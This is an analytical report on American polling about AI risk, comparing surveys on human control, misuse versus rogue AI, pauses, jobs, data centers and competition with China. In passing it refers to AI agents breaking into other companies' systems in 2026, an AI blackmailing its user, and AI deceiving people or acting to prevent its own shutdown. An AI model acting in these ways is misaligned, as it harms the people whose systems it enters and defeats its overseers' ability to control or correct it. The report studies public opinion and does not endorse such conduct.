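The firmest evidence of change comes from a question that researchers repeated. In 2018 a third of the sample said whether they agreed that "AI is a technology that requires careful management", while the others answered about robots, or about AI and robots. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Survey Results*, put the AI version to 4,000 Americans in January and February 2023, again through YouGov. Agreement rose from 84% to 91%, and the share who "totally agree" from 54% to 71%. (The researchers themselves give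 83% and 52% for 2018, because they combine all three versions.)

They warn that the statement encourages people to agree, which makes 91% a poor measure of how many people want strict rules. But it also encouraged agreement in 2018, so this can't easily explain a 17-point rise in total agreement.

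## Rogue AI, misuse and human supervision: what people mean by control

Labow reported that 8 in 10 Americans gave a high rating to keeping AI under human control, but they could have meant at least four different things by it. Some may have wanted protection from an AI system that acts on its own against people's wishes. Others may have wanted to stop people from using AI to hurt each other, or to keep a person in charge of decisions about jobs, loans and medical care. Some may have thought nobody should build an AI system that people can't control. One person can hold all four views, but they require different laws. Other pollsters have asked about them separately.

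### Rogue agents and human misuse

In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on September 30, Quinnipiac University's pollsters asked American adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirty-eight percent were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

The first two answers add up to 73%, but with the wording "could potentially", even someone who puts the danger at one in a thousand could sincerely be somewhat concerned. The 38% who were very concerned are a better guide to how many people seriously worry about human survival.

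Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more. Fifty-two percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Two percent volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% had no opinion. A 19-point gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance in a sample the size of Quinnipiac's March poll (1,397 adults).

Many of the people who fear for human survival are therefore not thinking mainly of rogue AI. At least 40% of adults must have been concerned about survival without putting autonomous agents first, even if everyone who chose agents shared that concern. Some of them may have been thinking of a terrorist using AI to design a virus.

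Brian O'Neill, an associate dean at Quinnipiac's computing school, said Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The results support "more worried" better than "much more worried", because respondents had to pick one danger even if they feared both almost equally. The percentages show how many people picked each danger and don't measure how strongly they feel.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) reported on a YouGov poll in which most Americans worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about misuse. Since both groups are majorities, some people must have expressed both fears. Quinnipiac's respondents couldn't do that, and only about a third of them put rogue AI first. The two polls found the same order with different kinds of question and sample, which makes that order fairly solid.

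People may worry most about misuse because they have already encountered it. Misinformation and scams were the top concerns in the Narrative Strategies poll in June. Distrust of AI companies could also contribute. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29% had "not so much", while 21% had some and 3% a lot. Quinnipiac didn't specify which humans might do the harm, so respondents could have been thinking of criminals, foreign governments or the companies themselves.

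An earlier YouGov poll, from March 2025, found a similar pattern. In it, 74% were concerned that AI could concentrate power in technology companies, while 37% were concerned that it could cause the end of humanity. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, cites the poll in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*.

Some survey questions combine misuse and rogue AI. The Bullfinch Group interviewed 2,000 adults online from September 6 to 11, 2025, for the advocacy group Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025). It asked whether they believed AI could "be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years. The question's two examples were developing biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons and "blackmailing users". Sixty-three percent answered yes, 17% no and 20% were unsure.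 Building a weapon with AI is misuse, but an AI system that blackmails its own user is closer to acting on its own, so people who answered yes could have been worried about either danger.

Real events can be just as hard to classify. One respondent might blame the 2026 break-ins on the agents, while another blames the companies that were testing them.

### Slowing down, stopping and setting standards

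Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. Forty-seven percent wanted the companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no opinion. CBS News found the same preference, reporting in its headline that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

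Quinnipiac's "stop" option describes a pause, because development could resume once somebody had evaluated the systems. Respondents had to guess how long that would take, and those who imagined a few weeks might choose the option more readily than those who imagined a decade.

In total, 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose slowing or stopping, while 64% told AP-NORC in the same month that AI was developing too fast. The difference may come from the questions and their answer options. AP-NORC asked people to judge the present pace, and someone who finds it about right could still want companies to stop and evaluate a powerful system before going further. Quinnipiac also offered two more cautious options, so anyone looking for a moderate answer could choose "slow down".

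Support was even higher for "guardrails", a term as vague as "human control" and as hard to oppose. Seventy-four percent thought it very important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, 17% thought it somewhat important, and only 7% thought it not so important or not important at all.

On a more specific proposal, requiring companies that develop AI systems to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, 86% were in favor and 9% against. Slower development was a drawback for at most 23% of the sample, since 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop. At least 9% of the sample must have supported the standards without wanting a slowdown or a stop, because 86% is 9 points more than 77%. The result is good evidence that people want independent standards but much weaker evidence of what they would give up for them.

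### How fast concern has risen

The Economist/YouGov poll of September 18 to 21, 2026, included 1,401 registered voters. YouGov reported that many Americans expected big benefits from AI but that concerns were rising quickly. Fifty-three percent of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

Pollsters who repeated broader questions found much less change. In Quinnipiac's polls, 55% of Americans in March and 53% in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good both times. The break-ins came to light between the two polls and don't seem to have changed many people's overall view of AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found that concern has hardly changed since it jumped in 2023, although the share who were more excited than concerned halved from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

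Both findings could be correct, because someone who already expected more harm than good in March could have become far more worried by September without changing that answer. Questions about strong feelings would detect this change, and the National AI Opinion Monitor, a survey series led by Rutgers researchers, includes one. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of adults who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the summer of 2026. Anger isn't the same as fear of losing control, though, and people may be angry about job losses or electricity bills.

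The overall average can also stay the same while groups move in opposite directions. In the Rutgers survey from late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans said they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By summer 2026, this had changed to 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, while the overall figure stayed at about 46%. Trump's return to the White House between the two surveys probably explains part of this change, since his rating on AI closely followed his overall rating in AP-NORC's poll. A rise in concern among Democrats could therefore look like a national trend in one poll and not show up in another.

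Survey questions about AI and human survival differ too much to form a trend, although their figures seem to show the steepest rise. In 2023, Quinnipiac found that 54% thought AI would threaten humanity and 31% that it would help, as reported in The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. YouGov found 37% concerned about the end of humanity in March 2025, and Quinnipiac found 73% concerned about a potential threat to it in September 2026. Read as a trend, these figures would mean that fear fell by a third and then doubled within 18 months. The wording more likely explains the difference, since people find it easier to be "somewhat concerned" about a potential threat than about the end of humanity.

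### A person in charge of the decision

For the latest Rutgers survey, the market research company PureSpectrum interviewed 5,154 adults online between July 5 and August 1, 2026. The sample was opt-in, with quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region. The researchers then weighted the answers by those traits and by education, internet use and whether people lived in urban, suburban or rural areas. Like other opt-in surveys, the Rutgers survey may still understate resistance to AI.

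The researchers asked about AI's role in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. In each case, fewer than 1 in 10 people would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% didn't want AI to play any part. Many of the rest would let AI assist if a person made the final decision. Thirty-four percent held that view for hiring and 26% for parole.

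Nearly everyone wants a human to decide, but people disagree about whether AI should help. A company that used AI to sort job applications before a manager read them would satisfy someone who wants a human to make the final decision, but not someone who wants no AI in hiring. Both people could give human control the top rating in AP-NORC's poll.

Whether people want AI involved at all depends heavily on the kind of decision. In the March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 81% wanted AI and a human to read medical scans together, 14% wanted only a human and 3% only AI. Hardly anyone trusts AI on its own in either survey, but the share who want no AI at all is more than three times as high for the decisions in the Rutgers survey. Whether a scan shows a tumor is a question of fact, and a second reader may catch what the first one missed. Deciding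 who deserves parole is a judgment about a person, and many people may think a machine should not make it, however accurate it is.

"Human supervision" can also mean very little in practice. A loan officer who approves 200 AI recommendations an hour is formally supervising them. The survey doesn't show how much time, information or authority the supervisor would need for people to feel that a human was really in charge.

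Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't seem to fully explain why people want it supervised. Seventy-two percent of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024, and 27% used AI every day. Among daily users, 48% were worried about it, compared with half of all adults. Katherine Ognyanova, a Rutgers professor who co-wrote the report, thinks people adopt AI because it is useful, convenient or expected of them, which doesn't require trusting it fully.

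Human supervision is largely a separate issue from rogue AI. A bank's AI system might work exactly as the bank intends and still reject thousands of loan applications that no person ever reviews.

### Not building what people can't control

The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey about AI systems much more powerful than a bank's software. The research firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, contacting them through text messages and a survey panel. It reported a margin of error of 2.2 points and said it selected all respondents at random. But random selection from a panel of volunteers would still leave an opt-in sample.

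Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) groups respondents by how they thought companies should develop two kinds of AI, after they had read a description of each. "Expert-level AI" would pursue complex goals independently and match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as running a research project from start to finish. "Superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks and could improve itself.

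| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| "Not bought in": never develop it, or only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 57% | 64% |
| "Ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| "Bought in": develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The 64% figure for superhuman AI combines two views. Thirty percent of adults said that nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% would allow it once someone had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. Convincing proof of safety and control would satisfy only the second group. The institute's title is accurate in referring to "regulation or prohibition", since support for prohibition alone is well short of a majority.

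The sponsor had an interest in the result, and the descriptions respondents read may have helped produce it. Respondents read that critics warn of "extreme risks" from superhuman AI and that it might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits, so the text wasn't one-sided. But many people had probably never thought about superhuman AI, and a few paragraphs can strongly influence someone with no settled opinion.

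Bryson Gillette also had people rate possible reasons for and against developing superhuman AI. Each of the four meanings of control has a rough counterpart among the reasons against, and these received similar ratings. Sixty-six percent thought that AI systems becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop the technology, and the same share said so of the potential extinction of humanity. Concentration of power in whoever creates the technology and the replacement of human decision-making each got 65%. The lowest of the six reasons got 61%. The institute's summary picks out the "top" reasons, but the gaps are too small for the order to mean much. Quinnipiac did find a clear preference when it made people choose between misuse and autonomous agents.

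Some of these answers are also odd. Twenty-three percent called the potential extinction of humanity a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some of them may have thought extinction too unlikely to count, which is the explanation Zhang and Dafoe suggested for the low ratings some people gave AI disasters in 2018. Others may have been confused by a question about good and bad reasons for *not* doing something. Sixty-seven percent thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, so at least a third of adults must have accepted both that argument for development and the extinction argument against it.

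Bryson Gillette scored respondents' knowledge of AI using 16 questions about what it can already do. Among those with high scores, 72% were "not bought in" to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those with low scores. Bryson Gillette concludes that people who know more about AI are more cautious, but the score may partly measure alarm. Respondents got credit for believing that AI can already deceive humans or act to prevent its own shutdown, and that belief is a good reason to be cautious.

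Other measures of familiarity show the opposite pattern. People who called their own knowledge of AI advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development, with 46% supporting it. But self-assessment is also unreliable. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, but on average they judged only 49% of 12 statements about it correctly, compared with 48% for all adults.

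Support for a pause depends on what else people can choose. Sixty-four percent of adults in the institute's survey supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. People rated each approach separately, so they could support both. A year later, Quinnipiac asked people to choose among options that included slowing down, and 30% chose to stop development until somebody could evaluate its safety. The surveys used different wording, and opinion may have changed between them, but many people who accept a pause would probably settle for a slowdown.

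Two-thirds of respondents also expected developers to eventually build superhuman AI, and three-quarters expected them to build expert-level AI. Half thought expert-level AI would arrive with minimal safeguards. Some may have backed regulation because they thought a ban was hopeless.

### Which safety measures each meaning supports

Independent safety testing fits more of these meanings of control than any other measure. Testers can check whether a system resists being switched off, which matters to people who fear rogue AI, and whether it will help someone make a weapon, which matters to people who fear misuse. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), by the survey company Verasight, reports a survey of 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19. It found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 89% supported making companies publish their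 safety-test results. The four answers on publishing add up to 100%, so Verasight evidently didn't count anyone as undecided, which may have raised the figures a little. Gallup found in 2025 that 72% wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests.

Gallup's respondents disagreed more about who should write the rules. Fifty-four percent said the U.S. government should, and 53% said companies should work together on a shared set. Only 16% would let each company make its own. People who distrust AI companies and fear that humans will misuse AI might not consider industry-written rules a form of human control.

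Because tests can find dangers but not stop them, people who worry about AI acting on its own also have reason to want a working off switch and an authority that can order a shutdown. In Verasight's survey, 80 percent supported giving the federal government power to block a risky AI system, nine points fewer than supported independent review. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters want the most powerful systems built only if people can shut them down.

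An off switch is less useful against misuse, because the system may be doing exactly what its user asked. Companies can check who their customers are and train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and prosecutors can charge people who use AI to commit crimes. Quinnipiac's results suggest that Americans worry more about misuse than about rogue AI, which is the chief concern of about a third of them.

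Keeping a person in charge of decisions requires rules for employers, banks, schools, hospitals and parole boards. Lawmakers could forbid AI from making the final decision, or give everyone a right to human review, without testing advanced models or slowing their development. Disclosure is a first step, since people can't ask for a human review if they don't know that AI made the decision. In the Rutgers survey, 76% said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants. The figures were nearly identical for companies using AI to make decisions about customers and schools using it to evaluate students, and fewer than 6% disagreed with any of these requirements.

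Meeting the demand that nobody build uncontrollable AI requires rules that apply before a product reaches the market. Seventy-six percent of adults in the Demand Progress survey agreed that companies should have to prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public. That rule would only partly meet the demand, because a company could obey it and still run a dangerous system on its own computers. Requiring a license to train advanced models would go further, as would pausing development.

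According to the news site Common Dreams, a 2026 bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and would ban AI that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut it down. The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal, and over two-thirds agreed with it. That is more than twice the 30% who told Bryson Gillette that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Part of the difference may be that the bill bans systems that resist shutdown, and even people who would welcome a controllable superhuman AI could support that.

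## Protecting workers, the environment and economic growth

Americans cared about jobs, growth and the environment long before AI became a political issue, so these goals attract attention more easily than keeping AI under human control. In Puck's *April 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,012 likely voters named the two biggest issues facing the country. The cost of living came first (46%), while 23% named jobs and the economy, 6% the environment and climate change, and 3% AI. A politician who presents an AI law as a way to save jobs can draw on a worry that many voters already have, but may have to explain the problem first when presenting it as a way to keep AI under human control.

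### Jobs

In a May 2026 Gallup and Bentley University survey of 3,270 U.S. adults, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Part of the rise reverses a dip in 2025, since Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives an earlier figure of 75%.

The share rose most among adults under 30, from 62% to 75%. Among those aged 45 to 59, it rose from 75% to 84%. The share of young adults who thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed fell from 14% to 5%. People at the start of their careers may fear that AI will do entry-level work, and people in their fifties have less time to recover from losing a job.

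Other pollsters found smaller majorities. In a YouGov survey of 2,064 adults for CBS News (2026), conducted May 13 to 15, 65% said AI would decrease the number of U.S. jobs, 18% said it would increase the number and 17% said it would have no effect. Majorities of Democrats (74%), independents (68%) and Republicans (56%) expected a decrease. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

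Gallup's and CBS News' results differ most for young adults, although both organizations polled in the same month. In the CBS poll, 57% of people under 30 expected fewer jobs and 21% expected more, compared with 75% and 5% in Gallup's. CBS gave no time frame, which may explain some of the difference. Its sample also came from an opt-in panel, which can be unreliable for this age group, as the poll about the Holocaust showed. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) suggests that young people are less worried because they know AI better. Gallup's results make that doubtful, since both familiarity with AI and negative views of it grew in every age group.

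Far fewer people fear for their own jobs. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 30% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% in April 2025. In a summer survey of 1,152 workers by the polling firm Echelon Insights, 37% were worried that AI could eliminate or replace their current job within five years (*July 2026 Consumer Omnibus Topline*, 2026). Many people who say the government should protect workers from AI must therefore be thinking mainly of other people.

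More voters think AI mainly threatens white-collar jobs than think it mainly threatens blue-collar jobs. In Echelon Insights' *February 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,002 likely voters, 41% thought that mostly white-collar jobs were at risk from AI, 13% thought mostly blue-collar jobs were, and 36% thought the risk was about equal.

Many Americans believe companies want these losses. The CBS poll asked, yes or no, whether AI companies and developers were trying to encourage the use of AI for each of four purposes. Seventy-eight percent said yes to replacing human workers, and 78% to giving the companies themselves more power. Seventy-one percent said yes to advancing science and medicine, and 68% to making tasks easier for people. At least 49% of adults must have said yes to both replacing workers and advancing science and medicine, so many people credit companies with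 good motives as well as bad ones.

The belief that companies intend to replace people could affect which policies seem fair. People who see layoffs as an unfortunate side effect of progress might be satisfied with help for those who lose their jobs, but those who think layoffs are the goal have more reason to want limits on the companies. Trust in businesses is also low. In Gallup's survey, 27% trusted them "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share with no trust rose from 29% to 41%.

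### Economic growth

Most adults in the AP-NORC poll rated growing the economy as an important goal for AI policy, but they may not expect AI to produce that growth. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports on a poll for Fox News that asked 1,001 registered voters whether AI helps or hurts six things. From April 17 to 20, 2026, pollsters interviewed people by phone or online, using a random sample from a national voter file. The poll's margin of error was 3 points.

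| AI's effect on | Helps | Hurts | Makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's privacy | 13% | 63% | 23% |
| Job creation in the U.S. | 21% | 56% | 21% |
| The national economy | 27% | 42% | 30% |
| People's daily lives | 33% | 38% | 28% |
| Voters' own personal lives | 26% | 30% | 43% |
| U.S. competitiveness with other countries | 38% | 32% | 29% |

Voters were more negative about AI's effect on job creation than about its effect on the economy. At least 14% must have thought AI hurts job creation without thinking it hurts the economy. They may expect companies to grow while employing fewer people. Echelon Insights' summer survey of 2,015 adults fits that explanation, since 39% expected AI to have a mostly positive effect on business efficiency and 18% a mostly negative one. More expected a mostly negative effect on the cost of living (33%) than a mostly positive one (16%).

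An earlier Economist/YouGov poll also found pessimism about AI's effect on the economy. In February 2026, 45% of Americans expected it to be negative, 17% positive and 24% equally positive and negative, according to Draeger's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) found that young adults were more likely than older people both to expect economic gains that benefit everyone and to worry that AI would replace jobs they depend on.

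A high rating for economic growth is therefore ambiguous. One person may want the government to encourage investment in AI, while another may want it to stop AI from damaging the economy. AP-NORC's wording covers both, so its result doesn't show how many people would trade safety measures for faster growth. Republicans who rated growth highly may more often have been thinking of investment, since 53% of Republicans in the Fox poll viewed AI favorably, compared with 43% of all voters. Democrats and independents were more likely to say that AI hurts than helps in all six areas, by at least ten points in each.

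### The environment

Between September 2 and 18, 2025, the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC) and AP-NORC surveyed 3,154 adults online and by phone about AI's effect on the environment. Seventy-two percent were at least somewhat concerned, including 41% who were very or extremely concerned. The sample combined NORC's probability panel with volunteers from an opt-in panel, and the margin of error was 2.4 points.

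Respondents were less concerned about other industries. In AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), 29% were very or extremely concerned about the environmental impact of cryptocurrency, 29% about meat production and 23% about air travel.

This order doesn't match the amount of damage, because meat production emits far more greenhouse gas than data centers do. AI is newer, and local fights over data centers have kept its demand for electricity and water in the news. Many people would also have to give something up to reduce the harm from meat or flying, while fewer feel they depend on AI.

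Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about every industry in the survey. The gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points, according to EPIC. Thirty-seven percent of Democrats and 28% of Republicans expected AI to do more harm than good to the environment. Forty-five percent of college graduates were highly concerned about AI's environmental impact, compared with 25% of people who hadn't finished high school.

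Developers build many data centers in rural areas, where people see less benefit from AI. Fourteen percent of rural residents thought AI would do more to help than hurt the environment, compared with 21% of people in cities. For the economy, the figures were 16% and 26%. Promising growth may do little to win over people near a planned data center who already worry about their water supply.

Some opposition to data centers probably comes from dislike of AI itself. Echelon Insights asked 1,012 likely voters about two kinds of data center in their own community, after they had read arguments about water, power, jobs and tax revenue. Its *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) shows that 58% opposed and 31% supported a data center to power AI, while 48% opposed and 40% supported one to power digital services such as online searches and video streaming. Opposition led by 27 points for the AI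 data center and 8 for the other, though both would use land, electricity and water. Voters may also have assumed that AI needs more power.

In February, Echelon Insights asked voters how five promises from companies would affect their opinions of data centers. Sixty-three percent said they would be more likely to support data centers if companies paid the full cost of their electricity and grid upgrades. The same share said so about companies investing in new power generation, and 62% about companies using less water and replenishing more than they withdrew. A law that made companies keep these promises would address most of the environmental complaints. It would do nothing to keep AI under human control, and it might speed up development by making data centers more acceptable.

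### Economic disruption or loss of control

The Foundation for American Innovation claimed in a July 2026 article that voters lean more toward economic worries than toward worries about AI escaping human control, but it gave neither the question nor the percentages. The closest matching question is in Echelon Insights' *March 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), an online survey of 1,033 likely voters conducted from March 12 to 16. The question is part of the firm's "core" set on AI, parts of which it repeats from month to month. The sample was opt-in, although the firm checked respondents' voter registration against a voter file, and the margin of error was 3.4 points.

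Voters read, "Which of the following risks of artificial intelligence do you worry about more?" They chose as follows, with the order of the answers randomized:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| AI "causing major job losses and economic disruption" | 49% |
| AI "eventually becoming powerful enough that humans lose control over it" | 33% |
| Neither | 18% |

The article reports that 42% of voters thought AI would be more helpful and 39% thought it would be more harmful. The March figures were 39% and 36%, so the article may refer to a later poll with the same question.

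The margin of error on the difference between the first two answers is about 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 16-point lead for economic disruption.

This result is compatible with the AP-NORC poll, in which about 8 in 10 adults rated each goal highly. For example, if 60 out of 100 people rate both goals highly, 20 rate only human control highly and 20 rate only protecting workers highly, each goal gets 80%. When a pollster asks the same people which risk worries them more, the 20 who favored only control choose loss of control, and the 20 who favored only workers choose economic disruption. If the other 60 split into 29 for disruption, 13 for loss of control and 18 for neither, the totals are 49 for disruption, 33 for loss of control and 18 for neither, as in the Echelon poll.

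Ratings were also nearly equal in a poll that asked about worries instead of goals. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 4,446 adults online in August 2025. *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (Davis, 2025) reports that 71% were concerned that AI would put "too many people out of work permanently". Futurism reported that 67% in the same poll thought AI would have consequences beyond human control. Whether a poll uses ratings or a forced choice therefore seems to matter more than whether it asks about goals or worries. Most people are concerned about both jobs and human control, and a forced choice shows which concern is stronger.

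Jobs are probably the stronger concern, but Echelon's wording may exaggerate the gap. The answer about jobs combines two harms, so it could attract people worried about either a recession or layoffs. The answer about control describes something that would happen "eventually" and only if AI became powerful enough. It leaves out people who take human control to mean, for example, a person reviewing a loan application, though they could have rated that goal highly in AP-NORC's poll. The Echelon poll also took place months before the public learned that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

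In September, Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about AI acting on its own or humans using AI to harm humanity, and again 33% chose AI acting on its own. The match could be a coincidence, since the samples and questions differed. Still, it suggests that about a third of Americans put rogue AI first when they have to choose, and that the break-ins didn't make this group much larger.

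Concern about jobs is more prominent in unprompted answers. Echelon Insights asked the 469 voters who had an unfavorable view of AI to explain why in their own words. Twenty-six percent mentioned trust and reliability, 21% job displacement, 15% overdependence or the loss of human input, and 8% environmental impact. Only 6% expressed a fear of AI dominance. Many people evidently worry about loss of control when a pollster mentions it, but few critics of AI bring it up themselves.

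The pollster's article for the Foundation for American Innovation argues that, for workers, economic change is tied to the question of who is in charge. In focus groups, young Americans worried that AI was shifting power from workers to employers. Someone with that concern would probably choose job losses in Echelon's question, even though their fear was of losing control over their own working life.

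### Which policies people want for workers

Nearly everyone can approve of "protecting U.S. workers" because the phrase doesn't name a policy. It could mean retraining people, supporting them financially, restricting layoffs or stopping some kinds of AI. These would have very different drawbacks, and support for one is weak evidence of support for another.

The highest figure comes from Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026), which reports that 70% of lower-wage workers would halt work on AI that might wipe out many jobs. Forty-nine percent thought they could lose their own jobs to AI, so at least 21% would stop such AI without thinking they could lose their own. However, lower-wage workers may have more to fear than other Americans, and the description of the AI mentions the harm but no benefit.

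In Axios' report on the survey, Rebecca Taber Staehelin, co-CEO of the workforce nonprofit Merit America, called for a national system to retrain workers as fast as technology changes. Retraining helps people adapt to the technology without stopping its development. People who want to stop it may accept retraining as second best or see it as an excuse for layoffs.

In Echelon's February survey, 58% of likely voters said they would be more likely to support data centers if companies invested in local job training and workforce development, 8% said they would be less likely, and 25% said it would make no difference. The question was about a promise from companies on construction and technology jobs, so it doesn't show whether voters would pay taxes to retrain an accountant who had lost their job to AI.

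Workers aren't generally hostile to new technology. In August 2025, a survey for the Economic Innovation Group's American Worker Project found that 57% saw it as more of an opportunity than a threat, including 55% of those without a college degree. This suggests that workers don't broadly want to stop AI, but the question was about technology in general, and workers who welcome better software may still object to a system that replaces them.

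Direct payments may be less popular. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, concludes that voters want the government to protect Americans and level the playing field, not to run the AI industry or hand out checks. This is the firm's interpretation, and its "protect" is no more specific than the one in AP-NORC's question. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey gives the interpretation some support, because guaranteeing displaced workers a good standard of living ranked second to last on its list, though the scores were close.

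Rules for employers could be popular without banning them from replacing staff. For example, about three-quarters of adults in the Rutgers survey backed the disclosure rule, which a company could obey and still replace half its employees.

People who want the government to protect workers also doubt that it will use its power over AI well. In the CBS poll, 67% said government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that AI is used appropriately. Eighty percent of Democrats and 76% of independents held this view, while Republicans were split, with 47% doubtful and 52% confident. CBS News reported that the doubters were especially likely to expect AI to eliminate jobs. Some of them may prefer a simple prohibition to a retraining program that officials would have to run well for years.

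## Competition with China: why polls seem to disagree

Opponents of strict AI regulation in Washington often argue that it would let China win the race to build the most advanced systems. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on the politics of that race, calls this a central argument for limiting regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said when announcing a 2025 Senate hearing that the country should beat China through innovation, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". If most voters agree with Cruz, many of the 8 in 10 who want AI kept under human control may drop their support for safety measures once an opponent mentions China.

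Pollsters have reached conclusions that seem to conflict. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) states that the public shares the White House's view of AI as a contest the country must win. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026), written for the polling firm Change Research, reports nearly the opposite. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, describes a poll in which being ahead of China ranked below both AI guardrails and copyright protection. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which Americans were divided.

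Some sponsors had an interest in the result. The Human Artistry Campaign, which commissioned the poll in Semafor, represents actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens. Gallup conducted a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that promotes American competitiveness in technology. Yet Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that the survey found overwhelming support for keeping safety rules even if they slow development. RAND, a nonprofit research institute, paid for its own survey from operating income and philanthropic gifts.

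Other polls came from news organizations and Pew. Fox News (2025) had a Democratic and a Republican firm run its survey jointly. Napolitan News Service (2026) paid for a poll as a service to its members. The most recent large survey on leadership is Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

The table starts with questions about leadership alone and ends with questions in which caution might cause the United States to lose its lead. Text in quotation marks is the pollster's exact wording, and the rest is paraphrased.

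| Poll and sponsor | Sample and date | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, self-funded | 2,000 adults, spring 2025 | Importance of the US being the world leader in AI development and use, from 0 to 10 | 37% gave it 10; 72% gave it at least 6 |
| Gallup and SCSP, from Vigers and Lall | US adults, 2025 | Importance of the US having more advanced AI than other countries | 79% important |
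| Pew Research Center, self-run | 3,488 adults, June 22–28, 2026 | How important it is for the US "to be the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence" | 43% extremely or very important |
| Human Artistry Campaign, from Jones | Americans, published March 6, 2026 | Importance of America leading China in technology; support for AI guardrails and copyright | Guardrails and copyright more popular |
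| Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, December 12–15, 2025 | "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States", or "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" | 80% careful, 19% rapid |
| Gallup and SCSP, from Vigers and Lall | US adults, 2025 | Keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or go as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% keep rules, 9% go fast, 11% unsure |
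| Change Research, from Swartz | 2,299 registered voters, March 23–28, 2025 | Stricter rules, even if American companies become less competitive | Majority for stricter rules |
| Change Research, from Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, April 3–7, 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the lead might pass to China | Majority for stricter rules |
| Napolitan News Service | 1,000 registered voters, March 9–10, 2026 | Bigger risk: limited regulation, or strict regulation "that might allow countries like China to become the world leader" | 43% limited, 33% strict, 23% not sure |
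| Politico, from Goddard | Americans, published September 16, 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, to reduce the risk of AI destroying humanity | Split |

### Leadership on its own

RAND's 72% and Pew's 43% are not directly comparable because the two organizations counted different answers. RAND's figure includes everyone who rated leadership 6 or higher on a scale where 10 meant critical to the national interest. Pew's includes only people who called it "extremely" or "very" important.

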